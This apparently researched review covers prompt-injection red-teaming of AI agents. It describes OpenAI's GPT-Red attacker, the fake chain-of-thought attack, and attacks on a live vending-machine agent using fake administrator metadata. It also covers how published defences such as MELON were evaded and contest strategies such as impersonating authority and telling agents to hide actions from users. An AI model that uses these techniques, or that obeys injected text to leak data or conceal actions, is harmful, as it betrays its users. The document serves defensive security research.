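GPT-Red had better access to the target than the human contestants did. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports that contestants could see the conversation leading up to the injection, try an attack and read the agent's response before submitting. But they worked by hand through a web page, while GPT-Red could test variants automatically and read much more detailed feedback. Access made a large difference for GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker. It did about as well as the humans when it couldn't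 test its attacks, and much better when it had the testing tool. GPT-Red still beat GPT-5.5 when both had the tool. Its training explains that gap, which is smaller than its lead over the humans.

Wallace and colleagues add that the result does not show that GPT-Red is better than people in general, since people may think of scenarios or classes of attack that it never tries. The contest supplied the scenarios, the goals and the places to attack, and coming up with these is a large part of what human attackers do.

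In another test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to steal data from a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini in ten tasks. Both attackers could carry lessons from one task to the next. They did about equally well on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding new attacks on the harder ones.

The researchers also tested GPT-Red against Vendy, an agent running a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents on real-world jobs, had installed the machine. Vendy talked to customers on Slack, changed prices and ordered stock. GPT-Red had three goals: to cut the price of an expensive item to the minimum of $0.50, to get Vendy to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. After practising on a simulation, it achieved all three on the real machine. Its attack included false metadata indicating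 that the message came from a trusted administrator.

GPT-Red's attack therefore carried over from a simulation to a live system, a step that many laboratory attacks are never tested on. But the simulation closely matched the real agent, and GPT-Red could see which tools the simulated agent used. An outsider would have had to build a similar copy or practise on the live system, where someone might notice.

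### The fake chain of thought

An early version of GPT-Red found a class of attack that OpenAI's researchers had not seen before, called a fake chain-of-thought attack. A reasoning model writes notes to itself, called a chain of thought, before it acts. The injected text imitates these notes, so the model may treat the attacker's conclusion as one it has already reached. The attacker doesn't need access to the model's real notes and can place the imitation in an ordinary search result. In one example, the search result contained realistic content, followed by a made-up policy, reasoning about that policy, and a command to send private data to the attacker. The defender cited the false reasoning as its own and ran the command.

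In The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* (2026), Choquette-Choo, one of the researchers, compares it to telling someone that 1 + 1 = 3 and that they have already checked the sum.

OpenAI then trained its models to resist attacks of this kind. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of a set of direct fake chain-of-thought attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%, which means ASR fell from 94.8% to 4.1%. The announcement describes this more loosely as a fall from over 95% to below 10%.

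This is the clearest case of an automated attacker finding a serious weakness before criminals were known to be using it, and of training largely fixing it. Others were likely to find the same weakness, since Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell independently described the attack in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026).

It is less certain how far the repair extends. The test attacks came from an attacker that specialized in fake chains of thought, and OpenAI had been training its models on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors for several releases. The result shows that GPT-5.6 handles new wordings of a strategy its developers knew about. KataGo also learned to beat the ring attack it had trained on, but then lost to slightly different ring attacks. A comparable test for GPT-5.6 would have a new attacker look for other ways to pass off its text as the agent's own work, such as a false record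 of something the agent had done earlier.

### How robust GPT-5.6 is

The published results for GPT-5.6 range from almost perfect to little better than even:

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Novelty compared with training | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | Familiar attacker and similar types of task, in new scenarios | ASR per attempt, Sol | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red in the 2025 contest's scenarios | Familiar attacker with new tasks and goals, adapting to GPT-5.6 | ASR per attempt, Sol | 3.77% |
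| GPT-Red's strongest attacks | Familiar attacker, with harder attacks than in training | Robustness | Between just over 50% and 89% |
| Withheld datasets | Familiar attacker, with new tasks | Robustness | In the same range |
| Agentic coding | Familiar attacker, with a whole domain missing from training | Robustness | In the same range |
| Human attacks from the 2025 contest | Replayed human attacks | Robustness | 100% |

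The exact figure in the second row comes from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), which also gives 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. These cheaper models had slightly lower rates than the flagship. They may be less able to carry out the attacker's task, as Debenedetti and colleagues found with weaker models.

The rates differ mostly because the tests count different attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) defines ASR in the first two rows as the number of successful attacks divided by the number of queries to the defender, so GPT-Red's early, exploratory drafts count as failures. For the third row, Wallace and colleagues tried each attack several times on a defender model, trained GPT-5.6 on the less successful half, and tested it on the more successful half, which leaves out the weak drafts.

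The effect can be large. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that GPT-Red makes 1,000 attempts: 60 strong attacks that succeed half the time and 940 weak ones that succeed 0.5% of the time. About 35 attempts succeed, for an ASR of 3.5%. A test that used only the 60 strong attacks would give the same model an ASR of 50%.

Splitting the attacks by strength is a demanding test of whether training on weak attacks protects against strong ones, and to a considerable extent it did. The Next Web reports that more than 90% of GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked on the original GPT-5 and fewer than 23% on GPT-5.6. But the split also has a drawback for the product, because GPT-5.6 was not trained on the attacks most likely to succeed.

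The graders also caused some of the spread. In one direct scenario, the defender's rules banned Unicode symbols, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which made the grader record a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers often exploit such ambiguous cases. OpenAI later revised the grading in its direct scenarios to remove ambiguities, so the very low ASR there may partly reflect fairer scoring. In the other tests, mislabelled or ambiguous cases sometimes make a perfect score impossible for any model.

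Direct injections may also be easier to resist, because the defender in those scenarios has an explicit rule that the message conflicts with. An agent reading a search result has to use some of the text and ignore the rest, often without any rule that mentions the attacker's goal.

The 84% figure for GPT-5.1 is a share of scenarios and the 3.77% figure for GPT-5.6 is a share of attempts, so the fall does not establish a twentyfold improvement. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* points out that at a rate of about 3.8%, a sizable number of attacks get through when someone makes hundreds or thousands of attempts. On the other hand, the test left out the extra safeguards around the model in OpenAI's products and gave GPT-Red more feedback than a real attacker would normally have.

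### Why the replayed attacks all failed

GPT-5.6 did best against replayed human attacks, even though they were among the most novel kinds of attack. It resisted every attack from the 2025 contest, although the grader wrongly counted one as a success.

People wrote those attacks and revised them until they worked on the models of 2025, but no one revised them against GPT-5.6. Most of the contest's models also ran without extended reasoning, whereas Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 at a high reasoning setting. They kept the contest's attacks out of this part of GPT-5.6's training, but the contest's organizers had given OpenAI the attacks on its own models for research, so OpenAI's developers at least knew what these attacks looked like.

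GPT-Red's results on the same contest's scenarios show that replaying stored attacks can miss a model's weaknesses. The stored attacks never worked on GPT-5.6, but an attacker that could adapt to the model succeeded in 3.77% of attempts, even though the scenarios were no harder.

OpenAI's older tests with fixed attacks have the same weakness. On known injections in email and other connected services, GPT-5.1 scored 0.649 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.971. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each scored a perfect 1.000, so that test can no longer distinguish between the newest models. On a set with stronger attacks in search results and function calls, Sol scored 0.910, up from 0.423 for GPT-5.1.

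It is hard to predict how well people would do against GPT-5.6 if they could adapt their attacks. GPT-Red was far more successful than people against GPT-5.1 in these scenarios, so most people would probably succeed less often against GPT-5.6 than GPT-Red did. But security depends on the best attack anyone finds, and people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't. The paper includes no tests of GPT-5.6 against live human attackers or against an adaptive attacker developed independently of GPT-Red.

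The examples of GPT-5.6's reasoning give some hints about what it has learned. In one, it calls the injected text "weird" and ignores it, which suggests that it detected something odd about the text that a better disguise could remove. In another, it ignores an instruction because the tool output is "untrusted". That reason is based on where the text came from, which is closer to the general rule that developers want. However, a model's notes are not a reliable record of why it acted, and a handful of examples can't show which kind of reasoning is more common.

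### What the training cost, and what it can take credit for

In the announcement, OpenAI reports that it tested GPT-5.6 for excessive refusal and loss of ability, and found its normal abilities unaffected. The training reward also favoured preserving those abilities, since it required defenders to finish the user's task as well as resist the attack. But neither the announcement nor the paper gives scores from the refusal tests. Figures would be useful here because He and colleagues measured utility in each of their comparisons and often found losses.

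There is also no published version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1 in many other ways, and in Zhang and colleagues' tests some large models resisted injections well without any training from the experimenters. The smaller controlled runs support the claim that training against a learning attacker makes a defender more robust, but they can't show how much of GPT-5.6's improvement over earlier models came from GPT-Red.

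Outside reactions were mostly favourable but cautious. Jessica Ji, who analyses AI security at Georgetown University, told reporters that human expertise would still be very important. TechRepublic pointed out that all the results came from OpenAI's own tests, and that independent testing would be needed to establish whether they hold in other applications.

GPT-Red also has known gaps because it had less training on images, attacks spread over several messages, and jailbreaks. If those attacks are rare in the attacker population, low ASR against GPT-Red is weak evidence about how GPT-5.6 handles them. People can help fill these gaps by giving GPT-Red a few examples or a general description of a strategy. It follows such guidance well and can produce attacks that use the strategy.

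### How far this is co-evolution

GPT-Red co-evolved with the defenders it trained against, but GPT-5.6 learned from a frozen, though extremely capable, attacker. OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before using it to write injections for GPT-5.6, so GPT-Red's weights did not change when GPT-5.6 became good at resisting a strategy.

Over several releases, the process looks more like co-evolution. OpenAI had trained a series of earlier attackers, each stronger than the last, and used their attacks to train every new production model since GPT-5.2, according to the paper, or GPT-5.3, according to the announcement. GPT-Red in turn trained against models up to GPT-5.5. Each side responds to the other, but months apart, so a new model's weaknesses can remain until OpenAI trains the next attacker.

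The Go experiments suggest a further test, which is to train the attacker again on the finished defender. Wallace and colleagues let GPT-Red test drafts on the finished GPT-5.6, but they don't report training GPT-Red further against that model. Such training could uncover strategies that GPT-Red doesn't yet use.

They expect more robust models to give the next attacker a better learning signal, and that attacker to make the next model more robust still. OpenAI has since described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can learn too little from a defender that almost never fails. If it learned from groups of eight single attempts, about 74% of the groups would contain no success at an ASR of 3.77%, and 99.6% would contain none at an ASR of 0.05%. GPT-Red can test many drafts before it submits an attack, so its final attacks should succeed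 more often than these rates imply. Even so, as the defenders improve, more of the attacker's computation goes into attempts that teach it nothing.

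## Tests in which people attack the defences

Wallace and colleagues replayed stored human attacks against GPT-5.6 but did not have people write new ones for it. People have attacked many other defences directly, often in public contests. One of the first was Tensor Trust, an online game that Toyer, Watkins and colleagues described in 2023. Each player guarded an account by writing instructions for a language model, which was supposed to admit only people who knew an access code. Players then wrote more than 126,000 attacks to get the model to open one another's accounts. Wallace and colleagues still use Tensor Trust as one of their tests of direct injection. Later contests tested agents that read email, edit code and handle money.

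### Twelve published defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of them, usually after testing with fixed attacks or a general-purpose search not adapted to the defence.

The automated attacks all repeat the same four steps:

1. Propose some candidate attacks.
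2. Try them on the defended system and score the results.
3. Select the most promising candidates.
4. Update the method of proposing new ones, and start again.

The gradient attack uses the model's gradients to help choose which tokens to replace. Nasr and colleagues consider this method unreliable for language models and used it on only one defence. In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model gets five tries at each case and reads the response and score after each one. The attack updates the model's weights after 32 such sessions. The model also reads the part of the defence's paper that explains how the defence works. In the evolutionary search, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites earlier attempts, eight at a time, while a second model grades each result from 1 to 10. The search keeps the best attack of each length and style so that one successful trick doesn't replace all the others.

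The experimenters ran the search against the eight defences meant for agents, using 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The search's ASR is the share of scenarios in which it found a working injection within 800 queries. The agent is Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in the last row, where the defence is itself a model.

| Defence | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, search | Median queries to first success | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
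| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| Meta SecAlign | 5% | 96% | 37 | 73% |

Spotlighting marks the text that the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Neither hindered the search much. PIGuard, a filter, resisted it best, but the agent completed only 39% of ordinary tasks with the filter, compared with 74% without it.

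A 0% success rate for the fixed attack did not predict security. That attack also had a 0% success rate against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, but the search succeeded against the same model in 75% of scenarios.

MELON relies on the attacker not knowing how it works. It runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, MELON attributes them to the text the agent was reading. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, the search succeeded 76% of the time without a description of MELON. Given a description, it soon found injections that told the agent to do nothing unusual when asked for a summary, and its success rate rose to 95%.

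### The defences made by training

Three of the twelve defences are models trained on attacks: Circuit Breakers, which targets jailbreaks, and StruQ and Meta SecAlign, which target prompt injection. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, often by imitating system instructions. Meta SecAlign's developers had reported an ASR of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the search raised it to 96%.

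None of the three had trained against an evolving attacker. Their developers produced attacks with a mixture of rules and optimization, then trained on them. Nasr and colleagues compare this with early work on image classifiers, where training on precomputed attacks also failed. Classifiers became meaningfully more robust only when developers optimized new attacks inside the training loop, and only against the kind of attack used in training.

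Data Sentinel is the defence whose training comes closest to including an evolving attacker. This detector has to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text it is checking, and it flags the text as an injection if it fails to repeat the key. It was tuned with a minimax objective, which means it was trained against attacks chosen to be as hard as possible for it to detect. The paper reports that it missed almost no injections.

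The reinforcement learning attack got past the detector in every case, despite the detector's adaptive training. In one test, the user wanted a text classified as positive or negative, and the attacker wanted it classified as spam or normal. The successful attack presented spam detection as the main task and sentiment as a clue to the answer. The agent then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as it would have with no defence. The detector was a small system built around one signal, so its failure is weak evidence about agents trained on many tasks and strategies.

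Meta SecAlign's ASR was only 18.9% in Yang and colleagues' AutoDojo test, which ran for six rounds. A search that was allowed 800 queries succeeded far more often, although the two tests differed in several ways. Low ASRs in the small co-training experiments, such as CoDeL's 8.1% on AutoDojo, might also rise a good deal under that search.

### People and machines on the same targets

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. Contestants typed injections into a web page and watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls. They did not know that some agents had a defence, whereas the automated search received the filters' confidence scores.

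People and the search attacked the same 29 combinations of scenario, model and defence. At least one person succeeded against each combination, while the search succeeded against 69% of them.

This comparison favours people, because it sets hundreds of contestants against a single run of the search. The search's results varied a lot between runs, so repeating it would probably have helped. If each run independently had a 69% chance of breaking any given scenario, three runs would break about 97% of them. The real gain would be smaller, since some scenarios are harder than others.

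Only three people attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two succeeded in fewer. An expert and a good automated attack were therefore about equally strong in 2025, and the crowd's advantage came largely from its size and variety.

The contest's success rates per submission are much harder to interpret. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions worked without Spotlighting and 43.7% with it. The scoring rewarded short injections, so contestants who had found one that worked kept submitting shorter versions. This pushed up the rate wherever someone had already succeeded, so the higher rate probably doesn't mean that Spotlighting helped the attackers.

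### The 2025 contest on indirect injection

Gray Swan's public contest in late 2025 tested models themselves rather than defences added to them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* analyses the contest's 271,588 attempts (excluding duplicates), of which 8,648 succeeded. The UK AI Security Institute helped design the scenarios, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) contributed to the analysis method.

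Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved software tools, 15 involved coding agents and 8 involved agents that operate a computer through its screen. The harmful action was always close to the agent's real work. For example, an attacker might have to get an assistant that is checking for urgent email to mark a message about a contract deadline as read. In most scenarios, the agent also had to hide the action from the user, so an attack failed if the agent mentioned it.

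The attackers' success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate was 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4.8% for Kimi K2. More capable models were not reliably safer. Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about the same on a test of scientific knowledge, yet attacks succeeded nearly twice as often against Gemini.

Only 0.5% of the roughly 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but contestants still beat it at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios (35%) included in the main results. If every attempt had had the same 0.5% chance and contestants had spread them evenly, they would have beaten it in about 80% of the scenarios. Its weaknesses were concentrated in certain scenarios, as with the models Anthropic tested on computer use.

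Successes against every model accumulated at a fairly steady rate, so contestants did not seem to be running out of attacks. For some models, including Meta SecAlign, the count rose faster after several thousand attempts, probably because someone had found a method that worked and reused it. Contestants beat Meta SecAlign without much trouble. The benchmark built from the contest contains 217 attacks that worked on it and 44 that worked on Claude Opus 4.5, even though Meta SecAlign faced fewer scenarios.

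### Whether attacks moved between models

After the contest, the organizers replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. How often an attack succeeded depended heavily on which model it had originally worked on. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5.

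The organizers suggest that attacks on robust models exploit something basic about how language models follow instructions. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also suggests that the most widely usable attacks may exploit weaknesses that the models share. But contestants could switch between models, and some may have improved an attack that already worked on several weak models until it beat a strong one. Such an attack would transfer well whatever weakness it exploited.

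The pattern matters for anyone who tests a defence on stored human attacks, because a hardened model can resist nearly all of them and still be vulnerable to the few kinds that work on hardened models. Fewer than 2% of the attacks in this benchmark were written against the most robust model, while about a quarter were written against Gemini 2.5 Pro or Amazon's Nova 1 Premier. Gemini 3 Pro followed 16% of the replayed attacks, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. That is a real improvement, but Gemini 3 Pro was not in the contest, so none of the attacks were written with it in mind.

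### What the human attacks looked like

The organizers used language models to sort the attempts into 27 strategies, and the average attempt combined four. Attackers claimed a legitimate reason for the harmful action in about half of the attempts, impersonated someone in authority in about 40%, and hid the instruction inside ordinary content in nearly as many. In many attempts they also told the agent to keep quiet, which the contest's rules on concealment encouraged.

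All but three of the attack strategies succeeded in 3.0% to 4.3% of attempts. The exceptions were emotional appeals (1.6%), writing in other languages (1.9%) and redefining words so that the harmful action sounded safe (1.9%). The best strategies against coding agents were mostly different from the best ones against agents that use a screen.

The fake chain of thought was the most successful strategy, at 4.3%, and people used it in nearly 14,000 attempts. GPT-Red, an automated attacker, found it separately, which supports the view that human and automated attackers draw on much the same strategies, at least when they work on similar scenarios. Nasr and colleagues likewise noticed no completely new strategy among the attacks their search produced. The attacks used encodings, foreign languages, invented system logs and false claims that the task was finished, all of which people had used before.

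The 50 most active contestants accounted for about 88% of both the attempts and the successes. The organizers also found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios and models, and four of those groups each came from one person. The attacks in the largest group told the agent that it was inside a simulation with its own control panel. The result of a human test therefore depends a great deal on whether a few very good attackers take part, and a dozen ordinary volunteers could easily miss an attack that a very good one would find.

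### Attacking layers of defence with little feedback

*LLMail-Inject* describes a contest that gave contestants much less feedback than Gray Swan's. They sent an email to a simulated assistant and tried to make it send a particular message to a particular address. They never saw the assistant's reply and learned only which steps had worked, such as whether the assistant had retrieved their email and whether a defence had caught it.

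The attackers knew which defence they faced and broadly how it worked. The four defences were a text classifier, Spotlighting, a language model acting as judge, and TaskTracker, which compares the assistant's internal activity before and after it reads the email. A fifth setting combined all four.

The main phase drew 370,724 submissions from 292 teams, and fewer than 1% got through every step. Persuading the assistant conflicted with avoiding detection. About 19% of the emails that a defence caught made the assistant call the email tool, compared with 4% of those that went undetected. Wording that made the instruction clear to the assistant often made it easier to detect as well.

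This conflict is the closest these contests come to a conserved feature, since an injection has to convey an instruction somehow. However, it did not give complete protection. At the last of the four levels, an attack also had to make the assistant find a profit forecast in another email and send it to the attacker. With GPT-4o-mini as the assistant at that level, 60% of the teams that tried eventually beat the text classifier, 32% beat the language-model judge, and 17% beat all the defences combined.

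Many of the successful emails read like normal office messages. In one, a supposed friend begged for a confirmation to be sent at once because the boss was shouting, and promised pizza and beer in return. A text classifier has little evidence that such an email is an attack, because people do write to each other that way. A judge that is given the user's request has more evidence, which may explain why it did better.

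The organizers then ran the contest again with stronger defences. They blocked attacks from the first phase along with close paraphrases, updated the detectors and added defensive instructions for the assistant. In the second phase, nobody beat GPT-4o-mini when it was protected by all the defences combined. But people did adapt, and the original text classifier caught only 43% of the second phase's attacks that had triggered the email tool, down from 60% in the first phase.

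The contest therefore amounts to one round of co-evolution with people as the attackers, and the defenders came out ahead. The defenders made all their changes at once, so it is hard to know which ones mattered. The second phase lasted only about five weeks and drew a quarter as many submissions as the first. The defenders succeeded by putting several different checks around a model, not by training the model.

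Models trained to resist injection did much worse on these emails than on older benchmarks. When the organizers replayed the contest's attacks, Meta SecAlign had an ASR of 32%, compared with less than 5% on earlier tests. GPT-5 with a high level of reasoning had an ASR of about 23%, compared with no more than 0.2% on any of a set of earlier agent benchmarks. Neither model had been a target in the contest, so these attacks were static, and people who could adapt their attacks to either model would probably have succeeded more often.

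The organizers also had GPT-5.4 sort the second phase's successful attacks into 12 types of technique and use the list to write 500 new attacks. Without revision, 18% of the new attacks worked on GPT-5.4 mini and 2% on GPT-5.2. People's ideas can therefore be passed to an automated attacker with fairly little effort, and the same could be done for an attacker used in training that has settled on a few strategies.

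### What people do that automated attackers did not

People may think of scenarios that GPT-Red never generates, but none of these contests tested that, because the organizers supplied the scenarios. An outsider attacking a real company would first look for a way in, perhaps through a supplier's invoice or a shared calendar that no one had considered a risk. The people who beat malware detectors by hiding one program inside another made a similar change of approach, unlike automated attackers that edited files step by step.

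Defences can also fail in long conversations. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues hired people to jailbreak models over several turns of conversation. These people succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that had kept the success rates of automated single-message attacks below 10%. Those defences and models are now old, and the attackers were users seeking harmful content, not outsiders hijacking an agent. But an agent that exchanges emails with strangers could have the same weakness, since an attacker can build trust over a week before asking for anything.

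The 2025 contest allowed only one injection and one turn by the agent, so it could not test attacks over several turns. GPT-Red also had less training on these attacks, so they may be where people are most likely to find something that GPT-5.6 was not trained against.

Human testers also bring knowledge of the setting. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) found that the instructions given to human testers tend to concern a particular field, such as healthcare, while those given to automated agents more often ask for harmful behaviour in general. A nurse or an accountant knows which unusual requests a colleague would accept without question. This advantage may not last, because developers can give such knowledge to an automated attacker. Information about how the defence worked was enough to raise the success rate of the search that beat MELON from 76% to 95%.

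Automated attackers have become much stronger. On scenarios from the 2025 contest, GPT-Red succeeded 84% of the time against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for people. This seems to reverse the finding of Nasr and colleagues, whose human contestants beat every target while automated search had a 69% success rate.

Part of the reversal comes from counting people's successes differently. For the 100% figure, a scenario counts as broken if anyone succeeded, while the 13% is an average. The contest's benchmark roughly shows how much this matters. It contains 109 successful attacks against GPT-5.1 and keeps at most nine for each model and scenario, so people must have beaten GPT-5.1 in at least 13 scenarios. The model faced no more than 37 scenarios, so people as a group broke at least 35% of them, and possibly far more.

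GPT-Red's lead over a typical contestant is still very large, and it had more training and feedback than the automated attacks of 2025. When the scenario and the place where the attacker can insert text are fixed, an automated attacker is now the better choice for a developer who wants to find as many working injections as possible. People are still useful for identifying which scenarios it should attack.

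Good human attackers may also be getting harder to find. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the best performer in the original arena was a lawyer. Attacking agents takes more technical skill than tricking chatbots, and Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do it. A falling success rate in future contests could therefore reflect fewer skilled attackers as well as more resistant models.

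### Live tests of co-trained defenders

None of the studies of co-trained defenders described so far tested the finished defender against people who could adapt to it. The closest test is of a different defence. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) proposes turning untrusted text into an image before the agent reads it, because models are less likely to follow instructions in images. To test this, seven paid experts spent a total of 144 hours attacking four models. They could see the agent's responses and tool calls and revise their injections.

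One of the four was GPT-5.5, and OpenAI had started using attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors in training before that model. With ordinary text and no image defence, attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded in 19.0% of AgentDojo's banking cases, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.4 mini. Seven fixed attack templates had succeeded against GPT-5.5 in only 0.8% of a broader set of AgentDojo cases. So a model whose training included attacks from co-trained attackers still failed in about a fifth of the banking cases when the attackers worked harder.

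The 19.0% figure combines the experts' attacks with automated ones. The automated attackers did not target GPT-5.5 directly, so their attacks were written for other models and replayed on it. The standard is also strict, because a case counts as a failure if any attack in the collection worked.

The result can't show how much the training helped, because there is no version of GPT-5.5 without it to compare it with. Claude Opus 4.7, which another company trained by its own methods, did slightly better, at 14.3%. GPT-5.4 mini may have had some of the same training as GPT-5.5 and did very badly, but it is a smaller model and the automated attackers targeted it directly.

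Gray Swan's arena could provide better evidence. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from Reflection AI, lists further rounds of the contest in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. On October 20, Gray Swan relaunched the arena with a larger contest called Indirect Prompt Injection Black. Kahn reports that it offered $300,000 in prizes, released new scenarios each week until November 2, and was sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. The new contest targets agents in the software that companies use to run them, so it is more realistic than the 2025 contest.

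Even so, a contest between commercial products cannot isolate the effect of co-evolution, because the products differ in almost everything. Isolating it would take two copies of one model, one trained on a frozen attacker's injections and the other against an attacker that kept learning. Contestants would attack both without knowing which was which, and the contest would need to offer enough time and prize money to attract the few people who find most of the attacks. With a model the size of those in the small experiments, this would cost little more than the $20,000 that Zhang, Baroian and colleagues spent on their seven experts.

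## Defences in deployed products

Developers keep attacking their own agents after release because outsiders attack them too. When an attack works, the developers retrain the model, release the new version and attack it again, much as Hotmail kept retraining its spam filter on new mail.

### Finding attacks before outsiders do

In December 2025, OpenAI announced a security update to Atlas, its browser agent, after an automated attacker had found a new class of injection. The attacker was a language model trained by reinforcement learning, and it could steer the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or even hundreds of steps. OpenAI's routine for Atlas works as follows:

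1. The attacker tests and revises its drafts in a simulator before submitting one, as GPT-Red does.
2. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent against its best attacker, giving priority to attacks that the agent currently fails to resist.
3. Engineers use the records of successful attacks to improve monitoring, the safety instructions in the agent's prompt and other safeguards.
4. OpenAI releases the new version to users and repeats the process. If it sees outsiders using a technique, it can have the attacker imitate that too.

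Some of the attacker's strategies had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports, so the announcement is good evidence that automated attackers can find weaknesses people have missed. OpenAI gave no attack success rates from before or after the update, which makes it hard to judge how secure Atlas became.

OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", so it aims to make attacks harder and more expensive. *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) reports that outside experts called the risk "a feature not a bug".

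Google hardened Gemini 2.5 in a similar way. It used an automated system that constantly attacks Gemini in realistic ways (Google DeepMind, 2025), trained the model on such attacks, and then tested the result with attackers that could adapt to it. In their 2025 paper on defending Gemini, Google's researchers concluded that adversarial training can make a model harder to attack without noticeably weakening it on other tasks, although the much smaller agents that He and colleagues trained often did lose ability. The Google researchers also warned that the training improves resistance to known attacks and that nobody can list all the possible ones, so a product needs other defences as well. For Gemini in its office software, Google also uses human red teams and outside programmes to find new attacks, which it then catalogues.

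Anthropic tested its Chrome extension with an adaptive attacker that tries and combines many injection techniques already known to work. It tested each model without safeguards, with the extension's original safeguards, and with improved ones, which separates the model's own resistance from the protection the safeguards add. Most human attackers also combine known techniques, so the test imitates them fairly well, but it can't show how the extension would handle a strategy nobody has used.

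### Results after GPT-5.6

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two tests of indirect injection with very different results for the same model. VentureBeat reports a similar spread for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, based on a February 2026 system card.

| Model | Attacker | Attempts | Outside safeguards | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red | Average over all queries | Off | 0.21% |
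| GPT-6 Astra | Replayed human attacks from Gray Swan's 2026 contests | 15 per scenario | On | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's computer-use test | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's computer-use test | 200 per scenario | Off | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's computer-use test | 200 per scenario | On | 57.1% |

The table can't be used to rank the models, because the attacks and the number of attempts differ between them. The rows for Opus 4.6 show how much an attacker gains from repeated attempts, and how little the safeguards helped against a persistent attacker. The percentages at 200 attempts correspond to 11 of 14 scenarios without safeguards and 8 of 14 with them.

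Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol more against GPT-Red than against replayed human attacks. Against GPT-Red, the attack success rate per query fell from 3.77% for Sol to 0.21% for Astra, an 18-fold improvement. On the replayed human attacks, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the rate per attempt would have fallen from about 2.1% to 0.6%, only about a 3.5-fold improvement. OpenAI had continued to train Astra against automated attackers in the style of GPT-Red, so the larger gain came against the kind of attacker used in training. This is consistent with partial overfitting to the attacker population, although some of the difference may come from how the two tests select attacks. OpenAI also describes the Astra version in the Gray Swan test as "safeguards-enabled", so the training may not account for all of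 the improvement there.

The 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol also shows the limits of old test sets, because the same model had resisted every replayed attack from the 2025 contest. Gray Swan's newer set has 1,810 attacks from contests held in the first quarter and April of 2026. OpenAI had not yet finished training GPT-5.6, so nobody wrote the attacks with it in mind, but some still worked on it. The two tests counted attempts differently and may have used different settings, so the size of the change is uncertain. Still, resisting every human attack from 2025 clearly did not guarantee that the model would resist all those from 2026, just as malware detectors did worse on later malware.

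Another test in the Astra card gave the agent a browsing task but no internet connection, only access to a simulated message board. Posts on the board encouraged it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions 52% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI classes this as a test of unwanted communication between agents and repeatedly revised it to provoke bad behaviour, so the 52% is not an estimate of ordinary risk. Still, the posts worked much like indirect injections, and GPT-5.6's training against GPT-Red had not taught it to ignore them reliably.

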